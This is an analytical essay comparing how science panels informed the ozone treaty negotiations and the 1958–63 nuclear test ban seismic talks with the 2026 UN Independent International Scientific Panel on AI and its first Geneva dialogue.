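The science panel's authors control their own summary. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) names the four scientists in charge of the latest edition, who work at the University of York, the University of Rwanda and two US government agencies, NOAA and NASA. NOAA's timetable lists two rounds of external review, in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In July 2026 the panel met in Geneva for five days to review the Executive Summary, which has now been published. The full report is due at the end of December. The timetable has no step for government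 approval, so delegates can object to the wording only once it is final.

Governments still influence the subject matter. In 2023 the parties decided what the 2026 reports should focus on. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) reports that their debate covered proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The 2026 assessment covers one such method, spraying particles into the stratosphere.

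The technology panel depends far more on the parties, who appoint its members and the co-chairs of its committees and send it specific requests each year. More than 150 unpaid experts serve on the panel and its committees, many of them from companies that make or use the chemicals. The experts write by consensus and record minority views.

The science panel tracks nitrous oxide, which depletes ozone, even though the treaty does not control it. In July 2025, however, the technology panel's methyl bromide committee told delegates that it had the expertise to advise on nitrous oxide but not the mandate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025). A year later, Lesotho proposed requesting more information, then withdrew the proposal.

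### From a 9% forecast to a 50% cut

The most influential ozone assessment came out before Article 6 existed. In the early 1980s several national bodies published their own reviews, and governments could cite whichever suited them. Robert Watson of NASA then organised a single assessment, sponsored by seven American, European and UN agencies. About 150 scientists worked on it, and it was published in early 1986 as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. It dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges, foams and spray cans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it forecast a loss of about 9% of the world's ozone by the second half of the 21st century if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at their 1980 level.

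In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this and nobody could yet prove the cause, so the negotiators largely set it aside and relied on the models' forecasts. In April 1987, scientists met in Würzburg, Germany, to run the competing models on the same control scenarios. The results were similar enough that delegates could no longer easily dismiss a forecast as the product of one country's model.

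Governments still settled the size of the cut by political bargaining. The United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs in stages, while the European Community at first offered only to cap production capacity. In September 1987 they agreed to halve CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998. No assessment had recommended 50%, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had calculated that a cut of about 85% was needed just to stop CFCs from building up in the air.

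Proof of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole came too late for the treaty text. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from Chile while diplomats met in Montreal. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, another international team organised by NASA, concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was mainly responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live, had fallen by 1.7–3.0% between 1969 and 1986.

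DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, the company said it would stop making CFCs. Few assessments have such a visible effect on a party with so much to lose, and only the summary of this one was public at the time.

The parties then tightened the controls after each of the first two rounds of panel reports:

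| Assessment | Meeting | CFC controls for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 |
| First panel reports, 1989 | London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Second panel reports, 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

They could do this quickly because adjustments to the treaty, which speed up existing schedules, take effect automatically, while amendments, which add chemicals, must be ratified by countries. A new finding about a listed chemical can therefore change countries' obligations without further ratification.

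### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

The technology panel has less protection when it judges one country's request. Developed countries had to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods, by 2005, but they could request exemptions for "critical" uses. Under criteria from 1997, the government had to find that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and the use had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee reviewed each request and recommended an amount, and the parties decided.

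Suppose growers ask for 300 tonnes of gas, enough to treat 1,000 hectares at 300 kilograms per hectare. If the committee assumes that plastic sheeting would trap the gas and make 200 kilograms per hectare sufficient, it will recommend 200 tonnes. The growers may reply that the sheeting doesn't suit their fields or costs too much. Because the technical assumption cuts their recommended supply by a third, their government has a strong reason to contest it.

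The United States asked to use about 9,900 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, or 39% of what it had used in 1991, much of it for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. European countries thought this was far too much for a chemical that was supposed to be phased out. The parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003, so they held their first extraordinary meeting the following March. They granted the United States 8,942 tonnes (35%), but allowed only 7,659 tonnes (30%) to come from new production or imports, with the rest from stockpiles. Later that year they added another 611 tonnes and rewrote the committee's working procedures.

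The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the United States used the exemptions to protect its strawberry industry, and that economic arguments crowded out precaution. The criteria encouraged such arguments. The committee could test whether a substitute killed the pests, but the word "economically" also made a grower's profit margin part of the technical review, and the government that requested the exemption judged market disruption itself.

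The committee's yearly scrutiny may still have helped. Exemption requests shrank over two decades, and 2025 was the first year in which nobody submitted one. But the treaty also exempts fumigation of traded goods against pests, without requiring this review. That fumigation uses 7,000–10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year, roughly as much as the whole American exemption for 2005, and over 85% of it escapes into the air. The committee reported this again in 2026, but it has no quota to recommend.

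### CFC-11, the gas that should have been disappearing

Scientists can check countries' reports against the air. For a long-lived gas,

ΔB = E − B/τ

where ΔB is the yearly change in the amount in the atmosphere, E is emissions, B is the amount already there and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 50 years for CFC-11. In round numbers, an atmosphere holding 5 million tonnes loses 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, somebody must have emitted 65,000.

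In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old fridges and insulation still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time. Changes in air circulation could explain part of what the team measured. But the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north, and other pollutants that arrived in Hawaii with the gas suggested eastern Asia.

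Two investigations narrowed down the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, by Rigby and colleagues, used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace where polluted air had come from. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. The existing stations covered too little of the world to show where the rest came from.

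In November 2018 the parties asked the science and technology panels for reports and all countries for information. The technology panel judged that someone had most likely restarted production for use in insulating foam. China, which had promised to crack down, inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average. The speed of the fall suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, and the parties never had to agree on text blaming China.

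### HFC-23 and the words "Eastern China"

They came close to such a sentence in November 2025, this time about HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate but does not harm the ozone layer, and the treaty has covered it since the Kigali Amendment of 2016 came into force. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) reports that the science and technology panels put the gap between reported emissions and those inferred from atmospheric measurements at 9,600–13,300 tonnes. That equals 142–197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the treaty's conversion factor of 14,800.

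One delegation wanted to ask the panels for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Others objected to naming a region, and the final decision requested only more analysis of the discrepancy in general. The governments took the words out of their own request, but the panels' reports stayed as they were. At the IPCC, governments could have argued about the same words inside the scientists' summary.

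The gap remained a year later. In Kigali in November 2026 the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for more work. They failed to agree on the arrangements for new monitoring stations, which would mostly be in the Global South. In July, Saudi Arabia and India had insisted that such stations be voluntary and not become a policing mechanism. Governments can therefore still limit what scientists measure, even when they can't edit the findings. Budget cuts can limit it too, and in 2025 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned that they threatened the US monitoring on which everyone relies.

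Governments can also fail to act on a finding. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. The technology panel has since reported much higher emissions for some processes. In November 2025 the parties couldn't even agree to ask for scenarios of what these emissions would do to the ozone layer, and several argued that the panels were already doing the work.

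### The price of compliance

The technology panel estimates how much money developing countries need to meet their targets, but donor and recipient countries first negotiate what each study will cover. In 2025 the parties spent a week on the terms of the latest study, including whether it should consider digital tools for repair workshops. They agreed that it should "take into account" these tools. According to EIA, the United States said repeatedly that the previous funding round had been too large.

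The panel's May 2026 estimate for 2027–2029 was $1.28–1.76 billion. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), donors attacked the assumptions behind it. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", and Japan got the panel to concede that its assumption that 19 more countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment was optimistic. China, Indonesia and others wanted funding to match the panel's figures. The donors sent the panel back to do more calculations using historical costs.

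In November the parties settled on $695 million, just over half of the low end of the May range. Only $360 million of it was new money, and the other $335 million was left over from earlier rounds. In 2023, by contrast, the parties agreed on slightly less than the roughly $1 billion the panel had estimated. The leftover money gives the donors' complaint some support, since a fund that can't spend its money has probably received too much. But the outcome also shows how easily the parties can depart from the panel's estimate when some of them have to pay for it.

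### Reorganising the experts

The technology panel has had trouble recruiting experts while its workload has grown. In July 2025 it gave the parties a choice between formalising subgroups within its overloaded committee on medical and chemical uses and splitting the committee in two. Kenya wanted more African members, Australia argued in 2026 that senior experts should not sit on the panel and a committee at once, and Saudi Arabia wanted to keep seats for countries with very hot climates. The panel admitted that asking its committees whether they needed restructuring might have produced biased answers. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties restructured the medical and chemicals committee and let the committees on methyl bromide and foams report every two years instead of annually.

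The experts' neutrality is also in dispute. Some replacements for the older gases break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in the environment. When the environmental effects panel rated its risk as minimal, the EU, Norway and Switzerland objected in July 2025 and pointed to newer studies. The United States, Kuwait and Trinidad and Tobago warned them not to politicise the science. Citing newer studies is a normal scientific objection, but the EU was also preparing laws on such chemicals, and its critics wanted to keep the replacements on the market. A year later the technology panel told the EU it was always "policy neutral", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the call it had just made for countries to align their rules on this family of chemicals.

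### Why did governments listen?

Peter Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at the EPA and the UN Environment Programme shaped the American position, and that the United States then pressured other countries. This explains why the United States acted before Britain and France, where the community was weaker.

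In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that scientists achieved little by speaking out individually, but that the authoritative assessments of the mid-1980s mattered because they narrowed the range of claims negotiators could plausibly make. After 1987 the technology panels brought in engineers from the affected industries, who found ways to cut CFCs faster than expected. Governments could then adopt targets knowing that engineers had worked out how to meet them.

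Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that agreement on the science can't explain the 1987 treaty, because the Americans and Europeans drew opposite conclusions from the same assessment. She stresses the role of "knowledge brokers" who translated it for politicians. EPA officials shifted attention from predicted global ozone loss, which was uncertain, to the buildup of chlorine in the air, which was much easier to calculate. The 85% figure came from the chlorine calculation, and it made a small cut look inadequate.

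A less flattering explanation is that the treaty made economic sense. American CFC makers had opposed regulation for a decade, but in 1986 their lobby group came out in favour of international limits. They faced possible controls at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too, and a ban would create a market for new, more expensive chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett cites a 1988 EPA estimate that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the United States had acted alone.

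Interests probably explain why the agreement was possible. But most of those trillions were the value of avoided deaths from skin cancer, which the EPA could estimate only because scientists had forecast the loss of ozone. DuPont's managers also had new evidence between 4 and 24 March 1988, while the company's interests hardly changed. Litfin gives the best account of the 1987 bargain, which was made when the science still left a wide choice. Parson's account fits the following years better, because the parties tightened the controls so soon after the panels had shown that this was feasible.

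### Measuring air and measuring models

AI resembles ozone in that most governments can't do the measurements themselves. A few monitoring stations traced the CFC-11 emissions, and only a few institutes and companies can properly test a frontier model. AI production is also concentrated, at least at the frontier.

The differences are larger. The 1987 treaty covered eight chemicals, each with a known formula, while a model's dangerous abilities are hard to separate from its useful ones. A model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Substitutes for CFCs became available, but a government that wanted to restrict such a model would have no harmless alternative to offer.

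However, that advantage was partly a result of the treaty. Birmpili (2018), then head of the Ozone Secretariat, recalls in *Montreal Protocol at 30* that in the 1980s alternatives to CFCs were "either non-existent or considered too costly or unfeasible", and writes that the Protocol gave industry the signal to invest in them. Limits on AI might likewise encourage companies to develop safer designs, but nobody has yet shown that a safer design could do the same work as current ones.

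The underlying science is also younger. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose an expert commission on AI similar to the environmental panels, but see the immaturity of the research as one of the main difficulties. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which mixes everyone's emissions and lets scientists at a station in South Korea check a factory in Shandong without permission. Testers can examine an open-weight model without permission once it is public, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and they may not know that an unannounced model exists.

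## Seismic data in the nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on all nuclear tests, and they needed to know whether a network of seismic stations could tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Scientists in South Korea could trace CFC-11 to eastern China because the gas had escaped into the air, but a bomb exploded deep enough underground releases nothing into the air, and the only sign abroad is a tremor much like a small earthquake. The scientists who estimated how well the network would work were employed by the governments it would monitor, all of which were still testing bombs.

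The United States wanted a control system before any ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the monitoring before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but agreed in May. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant to find out whether one was possible.

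### One explosion and 180 stations

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from eight countries. They had one accepted method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips sideways, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground drops first. A clear drop therefore rules out an explosion. The method fails when the first movement is too small to see against the ground's background trembling.

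The experts thus had to know how strong a signal a bomb of a given size would produce, but they had data from only one contained underground test, Rainier, which the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT), compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons and opposed a ban, announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to about 2,300 miles (3,700 km), based on a recording in Alaska.

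The delegations considered three networks:

| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 (Western estimate) |
| American | About 650 | Identifies 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British | About 170, plus ships | Identifies 90% of earthquakes that resemble a 5-kiloton explosion, but few at 1 kiloton |

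James Fisk, the American chairman, suggested a report that listed all three systems with their strengths and limits. His Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only a report with one system. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the British system was an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. On 11 August the two sides settled on a version of it anyway. The figure of 170 to 180 posts on land and sea remained the basis of the negotiations for three years.

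The British network would leave unidentified about one in ten earthquakes the size of a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors might have to visit the sites. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100. The final report gave the number as 20 to 100, in a sentence reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* This range, which looks like a margin of error, also recorded the two sides' positions.

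Jacobson and Stein point out that the experts treated thin evidence inconsistently. The experts declined to recommend a system for detecting high-altitude tests because they had no test data, but they recommended one for underground tests based on a single explosion.

### The news from Nevada

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had finished a last series of tests before a voluntary pause, several of them underground. The most useful were Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at about 20. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the experts had expected based on Rainier.

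A small loss of signal matters because weak earthquakes are so common. Each unit of seismic magnitude means a wave ten times as large, so a signal at 60% of the expected strength is 0.22 units lower (log₁₀(1/0.6)). Earthquakes become roughly ten times as frequent with each unit down the scale, so a drop of 0.22 units means that about 1.7 times as many earthquakes (10^0.22) resemble a given bomb. The United States told the Soviet delegation that the number of such earthquakes was "about double". The first movement was also harder to read, so the network would identify a smaller share of these earthquakes. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about 5-kiloton explosions was true of explosions of about 20 kilotons.

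According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, presented the results to officials on 30 December, and everyone agreed that the United States had to reopen the question. Some journalists already knew about the data, but the officials decided to risk a leak and tell the Soviet delegation first, on 5 January. Killian's paper listed five options: ban only tests in the atmosphere, improve the network, use inspections more efficiently, allow underground tests below a certain yield, or give up on limits altogether. The officials did not choose one, so the American delegation arrived in Geneva with no solution to offer beyond a request for more technical talks.

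Within days, a panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner proposed ways to improve the network without adding manned posts. The panel met on 6 and 7 January and recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and about 35 small automatic stations around each post in earthquake zones, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959). Jacobson and Stein think the government presented the raw data partly because its agencies could not have agreed on a reasonable proposal to go with it. Eisenhower also felt obliged to tell the truth, and opponents of a ban could easily have leaked the results.

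Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the data. He argued that new information could always turn up, so diplomats needed a fixed basis, and that the treaty's control organisation could deal with the problem later. This was a reasonable way to run a negotiation, but the United States would have had to sign a treaty based on performance figures it no longer believed. The American negotiator, James Wadsworth, later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

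Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, 30 to 35 times the experts' figures. The January data can explain only part of this increase. Even if the number of earthquakes doubled and the network identified none of them, instead of nine in ten, the total would rise only 20-fold. Romney was probably also assuming more earthquakes. Richards and Zavales report that he put the number of magnitude 4 or greater at about 20,000 a year worldwide, compared with a modern figure of about 7,500.

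### The big hole

The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation, a defence research organisation, study how a country might hide a test. An ordinary underground explosion permanently deforms the rock around it. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could then look like a 1-kiloton test.

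A monitoring system has to cope with cheating, and the 1958 experts had paid little attention to it, but Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it. A stronger objection was that muffling a nuclear test in a cavity might not be practical. Berkner's panel thought a tenfold reduction in the seismic signal more likely than the theoretical 300-fold one. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. The United States then planned a cavity for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

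### Two lines through the same explosions

In November 1959 the Soviet Union finally agreed to technical talks on the new data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the talks from the verbatim records. The American scientists had instructions to update the estimates, but Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding. He complained that the Americans had not used the seismograph it specified. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, Soviet or American, met the specification.

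The two sides also disagreed about which readings to count. A layer in the Earth's upper mantle bends seismic waves away from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, so those stations record weak signals. The Soviet scientists excluded these stations, along with two in California that had given low readings, and calculated a magnitude of 5.1 for Blanca. The Americans used every station and got 4.8. The Soviet argument had a sound physical basis, but each exclusion raised the average.

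For the link between yield Y (in kilotons) and magnitude M, the Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists dropped the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and proposed M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. With the rule of thumb above, the two formulas have these consequences:

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Extra earthquakes under the American formula |
|---|---|---|---|
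| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 times as many |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 times as many |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 times as many |

The choice of formula made a large difference for small bombs and almost none for large ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000 and the Soviet side 7,400, a ratio of 3.4, which is almost exactly what the formulas predict. The Soviet scientists lowered their estimate to 3,000 in their final report, a reduction the formulas can't explain.

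Later research supported a relationship between the American and Soviet ones. A 1981 formula for the Nevada test site that Richards and Zavales quote, M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for 1 kiloton, halfway between the two sides' values. Fedorov had complained that the argument was "boiling down to horse-trading", but splitting the difference would have given nearly the right answer, though nobody could have known that at the time.

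The group failed to agree on a common assessment. Its report contained some shared recommendations for better equipment and a separate statement from each of the three delegations. Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The Soviet government accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system.

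### An honest correction that suited the opponents

There is good evidence that the American correction was sincere. The signals were weaker than expected, and Killian's committee, which announced the results, generally favoured a ban. The physicist Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, had presented a paper in 1958 arguing that it was impossible to muffle an underground explosion. A year later he appeared with Latter in Geneva and defended the theory that it could be done, which weakened the case for a ban.

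Opponents still used the correction. On 23 December 1958, a week before the officials met, the AEC wrote to the State Department that the data called for a new position, which was to ban atmospheric tests and leave underground tests for later. The following month its chairman, McCone, wrote in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles* that scientists agreed the Geneva network was inadequate but disagreed about whether it could be improved enough. Killian's paper offered several ways to fix this problem, but the AEC treated it as a reason to postpone the underground ban, which it could do without distorting the measurements.

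The Soviet scientists had a similar mixture of motives. Barth finds that in 1959 every scientist's technical position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He finds no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their arguments, and the American instructions did not tell the scientists to stress disagreement. Because the data were uncertain, both groups could in good faith defend the answer that suited their side.

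The form of the 1958 agreement made matters worse because the number of control posts was both a technical estimate and a concession by a secretive state about how many foreign inspectors it would admit. When the estimate changed, the United States could restore the promised performance only by asking for more equipment, posts or inspections on Soviet territory. For the Soviet Union, accepting the data meant accepting more intrusion for the same treaty. Time found it ironic that the Russians had embraced the network "as if they had thought of it themselves". A correction in Geneva needed the consent of the government that stood to lose from it, whereas Yoshua Bengio could add a warning about new AI results to the International AI Safety Report on his own authority.

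Fisk's idea of listing three networks would probably have made revision easier, because new data would have changed each network's performance figures without breaking an agreement. The list would also have given the diplomats less to build on, which is presumably why Fedorov resisted it.

### The treaty that left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Seismic stations measure magnitude directly, so the two sides no longer had to agree on yields. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that everyone also paused smaller tests. They still disagreed about inspections. By 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. Because the rock differs, magnitude 4.75 turned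 out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, so the threshold would have allowed the United States larger tests.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the conference collapsed the following January. In July 1962 the United States announced new seismic results, which this time strengthened the case for a ban. Its earlier count of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. With better data, the estimated yearly number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 to about 40, and the estimate for those above 4.0 fell from 600 to 170.

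Favourable findings also proved hard to introduce. Soviet delegates derided them, and several non-aligned countries were sceptical until American and British scientists had spent weeks explaining them. The United States did not ask for another joint expert group. According to Jacobson and Stein, officials in Washington now doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a group. After the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy reduced the American demand to eight to ten inspections a year, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

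In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty contained no monitoring system and allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. This was close to what the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended in December 1958. The seismic dispute was one reason the ban left out underground tests. Many senators would probably have opposed a complete ban even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on how many inspections to allow, and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

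Those tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked. They learned that the first movement of the ground, which the 1958 experts had relied on to tell earthquakes from explosions, was very unreliable. They also learned that waves along the Earth's surface were a better guide, because an earthquake's are on average more than six times as strong as those from an explosion whose deep waves are the same size. Berkner's panel had listed surface waves as promising in January 1959, but nobody had yet tested the method on enough explosions. Romney had told Congress to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number was about zero.

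Diplomats completed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996. The US National Science Foundation (NSF 1996) described the treaty's seismic network as having 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The total, 170, is the same as the number of land posts in the British proposal of 1958.

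## The UN scientific panel on AI and the Geneva dialogue

Diplomats met in Geneva on 6 July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They had a report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published five days earlier. The panel's 40 experts had each promised to take no instructions from any government. The diplomats at the nuclear test ban talks that began in Geneva in 1958 had no report from experts who had made such a promise.

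### How much say for governments

In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (an American think tank) and Oxford University, proposed pairing a broad UN report with a faster one led by scientists. Governments would help shape the UN report without delaying the findings that go out of date soonest. But the two reports could disagree, and governments could then choose between them, as they could with the ozone reviews of the early 1980s.

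In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) kept to a single panel but added a political level. The text of their plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), describes a council of 40 states, plus a committee and four working groups with 15–20 experts each, for a total of 75–100 experts. The council, which could review the report, might have worked faster than the IPCC's much larger plenary, but 153 UN members would have had no seat on it.

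In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes the negotiations that followed. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the panel and more say over nominations. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance. Andresen and colleagues had found much the same split over government influence in environmental bodies.

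The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text.

| Question | What governments decided |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but no military uses |
| Output | A yearly summary report that informs policy without prescribing it, plus optional briefs |
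| Audience | The Global Dialogue, with up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |
| Choosing and weighing evidence | Left to the panel |
| Reviewing drafts | Left to the panel |
| Settling and recording disagreements | Left to the panel |

The IPCC's member governments write its rules of procedure. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its rules and then apply them. This keeps governments out of the rule-making, but outsiders can't hold the panel to a procedure it hasn't published.

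The panel decided that the ban on military subjects also covers malicious uses of chemistry and biology "to the extent that they concern military domain". This is hard to apply because a model that can help a lone attacker grow a pathogen can also help an army do so, and the panel has not said how it will separate the two.

### The appointment

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a place. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly 40 names for the 40 seats, so the Assembly had no other candidates to choose from.

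In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and the other 74 members abstaining or not voting. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, but now objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the initiative but saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated.

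Better disclosure might satisfy Ukraine, but it wouldn't address the American objection, which concerned the UN's authority and would apply even to a flawless report. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote. The members come from 37 countries, and China and Germany also have two each.

Guterres welcomed the appointment because the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and he doubts that governments can shield the panel from the industry's influence.

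### A month and a half of writing

The panel first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half", using data up to May. Governments had set the deadline by tying the report to the Dialogue. The panel called the report preliminary and put off wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

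Governments had even less time to read the report, which they received on Wednesday 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Many delegates probably relied on the summary.

In its chapter on economics, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The summary misstates this as "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", with no mention of the United States. A delegate from Kenya could easily read this as a global figure and be reassured by it, since the summary uses it to show that technology can create jobs.

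The report's scope was very wide for the time available. It covers seven domains, from science and health to child safety, with examples ranging from eye screening in India to electronic waste. This gave delegates some of what the International AI Safety Report had dropped when it narrowed to emerging risks. Most topics get only a paragraph or a bullet point.

Much of the report is about who has AI and who doesn't. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It also says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Any summit relying on test results would face this problem.

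### Whose evidence

The panel also depends on that goodwill. Its box on hacking describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other advanced models found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The box's sources for this include Anthropic's own announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which had used the model on its Firefox browser.

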